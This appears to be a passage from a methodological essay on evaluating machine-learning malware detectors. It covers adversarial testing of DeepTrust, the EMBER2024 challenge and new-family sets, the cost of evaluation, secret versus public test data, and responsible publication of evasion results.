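DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of networks and outputs the score of only one of them. An attacker guided by the score can be misled when it starts coming from a different network, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's strength to this. The same design is a reason to test DeepTrust with an attack built for it, such as one that lowers all the networks' scores at once. The competition used a standard attack for every entry, so a tailored one might well reduce the 19.9% further.

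### Malware that every product missed

EMBER2024 has no attackers, but it includes two sets of difficult malware that an evaluator could use for other parts of the protocol. One is the "challenge set", the 6,315 files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. The other is 2,709 test files from 75 families that were absent from training and had at least ten test files each.

When Joyce and colleagues mixed the new-family files with the harmless test files, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate was 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 for the ordinary test and 0.5722 for the challenge set. They conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families. But malware made up only 0.9% of the new-family test, compared with half of the ordinary one, and a smaller share of malware lowers precision even if the detector works equally well. At the ordinary test's detection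 rate of 94.48% and a 1% false-positive rate, precision would fall from about 99% to 46% in the new mix. Mixing 2,709 files from familiar families with the same harmless files would have shown how much of the drop comes from novelty.

The challenge set is clearly harder than the new families, because its score is far lower even though its share of malware is higher, at 2.0%. So a new family is not necessarily especially hard to detect. The files that every product missed probably include both altered versions of old malware and new families, but Joyce and colleagues do not score these separately. They also do not report a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate for either the challenge set or the new families.

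The challenge set was drawn from all 64 weeks of the collection to make it as large as possible. The training data came from 52 of those weeks, so many challenge files are no newer than the training data. Near copies were removed only within the same week, so a challenge file from May could have a near copy in the training data from June. The labels and features are also public, so anyone can tune a detector to the set. It is useful for comparing research ideas, but a vendor's score on it in 2026 would not be a held-out result.

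The people who wrote these files also had no access to the detector in the study. Their files evaded about 70 commercial products, or at least the versions on VirusTotal, but were not designed to evade this LightGBM model. An evaluator could combine the approaches by giving a team of attackers challenge-set files from after the training period.

### Is it worth the cost?

A full evaluation can take a lot of computation and time. *REPLICANT*, which describes itself as the largest study of its kind, reports 379,680 attack evaluations on Android detectors. The worked design would take over a year from the freeze to the result, and by then the company may have replaced the detector.

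Much of the protocol takes little computing time. Zaro's main experiment, with five seeds and every withheld family, took 76 minutes on a single graphics processor. An evaluator can run such tests first and pay human attackers only for detectors that pass. The prizes in the 2020 competition came to $6,000 in cloud credits, not counting the organisers' work on the platform. Small prizes attract limited effort, so if every attack in such a contest fails, that is weak evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who stands to make millions.

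A slow test can still be useful if the company updates only the data in the meantime and keeps the same features and model, because the result then applies to its method of building detectors. Where that is unrealistic, a shorter sealed period is better than none, as long as the claim covers an equally short period.

### Secret tests and open science

Other researchers can't repeat a test on private data, and they have to trust that the evaluator labelled the data properly. Anyone can find errors in a public test set, as the long series of corrections to CIC-IDS2017 shows, but designers can also tune their detectors to a public set.

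The evaluator can keep the samples secret but publish the rules, code and planned analysis before the test, along with hashes of the sealed files to prove that nobody swapped them later. Commercial testers already do some of this. AMTSO, an industry body for antivirus testing, records in *Testing Ground Labs Android Malware Detection Test August 2025* (2025) that the laboratory posted its test plan publicly on 26 August and began the test the next day. A second laboratory could check the labels in confidence, and the evaluator could release the data after retiring it.

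Some organisers have kept far more secret. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) describes a 2019 challenge in which teams received only unnamed features and did not know which attacks the organisers would use. The paper defends the secrecy about attacks as realistic, because defenders don't know what attackers will do. Hiding the feature names also stops designers from using what they know about a withheld family. But real designers choose their own features, and nobody can check an unnamed feature for shortcuts, so hiding the names seems a poor choice for testing a product.

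### Publishing evasions that work

The last step of the protocol carries a risk, because a published evasion may help criminals. The altered files from the 2020 competition had some effect on products they weren't built to evade. When CUJO AI uploaded ten of the original samples to VirusTotal, 79% of products flagged them on average, compared with 62% for the winners' altered versions.

Microsoft nevertheless required the top contestants to publish their strategies so that others could build defences against them. Publication also exposed the scoring error, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed. If a vendor is allowed to keep every successful attack secret, it can also hide a bad result by claiming that publishing it would be dangerous.

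An evaluator can publish the detection rates, the general type of change made to the files, and the number of queries and hours each attack needed, while withholding the altered files and the code that made them. The detector's vendor should get the working examples immediately, and other researchers can apply for them under an agreement. The evaluator should also warn vendors of similar detectors, since one evasion may work on several products. A deadline for publishing further details, agreed before the test, would give vendors time to respond without letting them delay publication indefinitely. If a weakness can't be fixed by then, the evaluator can withhold the method for longer but should still publish the detector's failing score on time.
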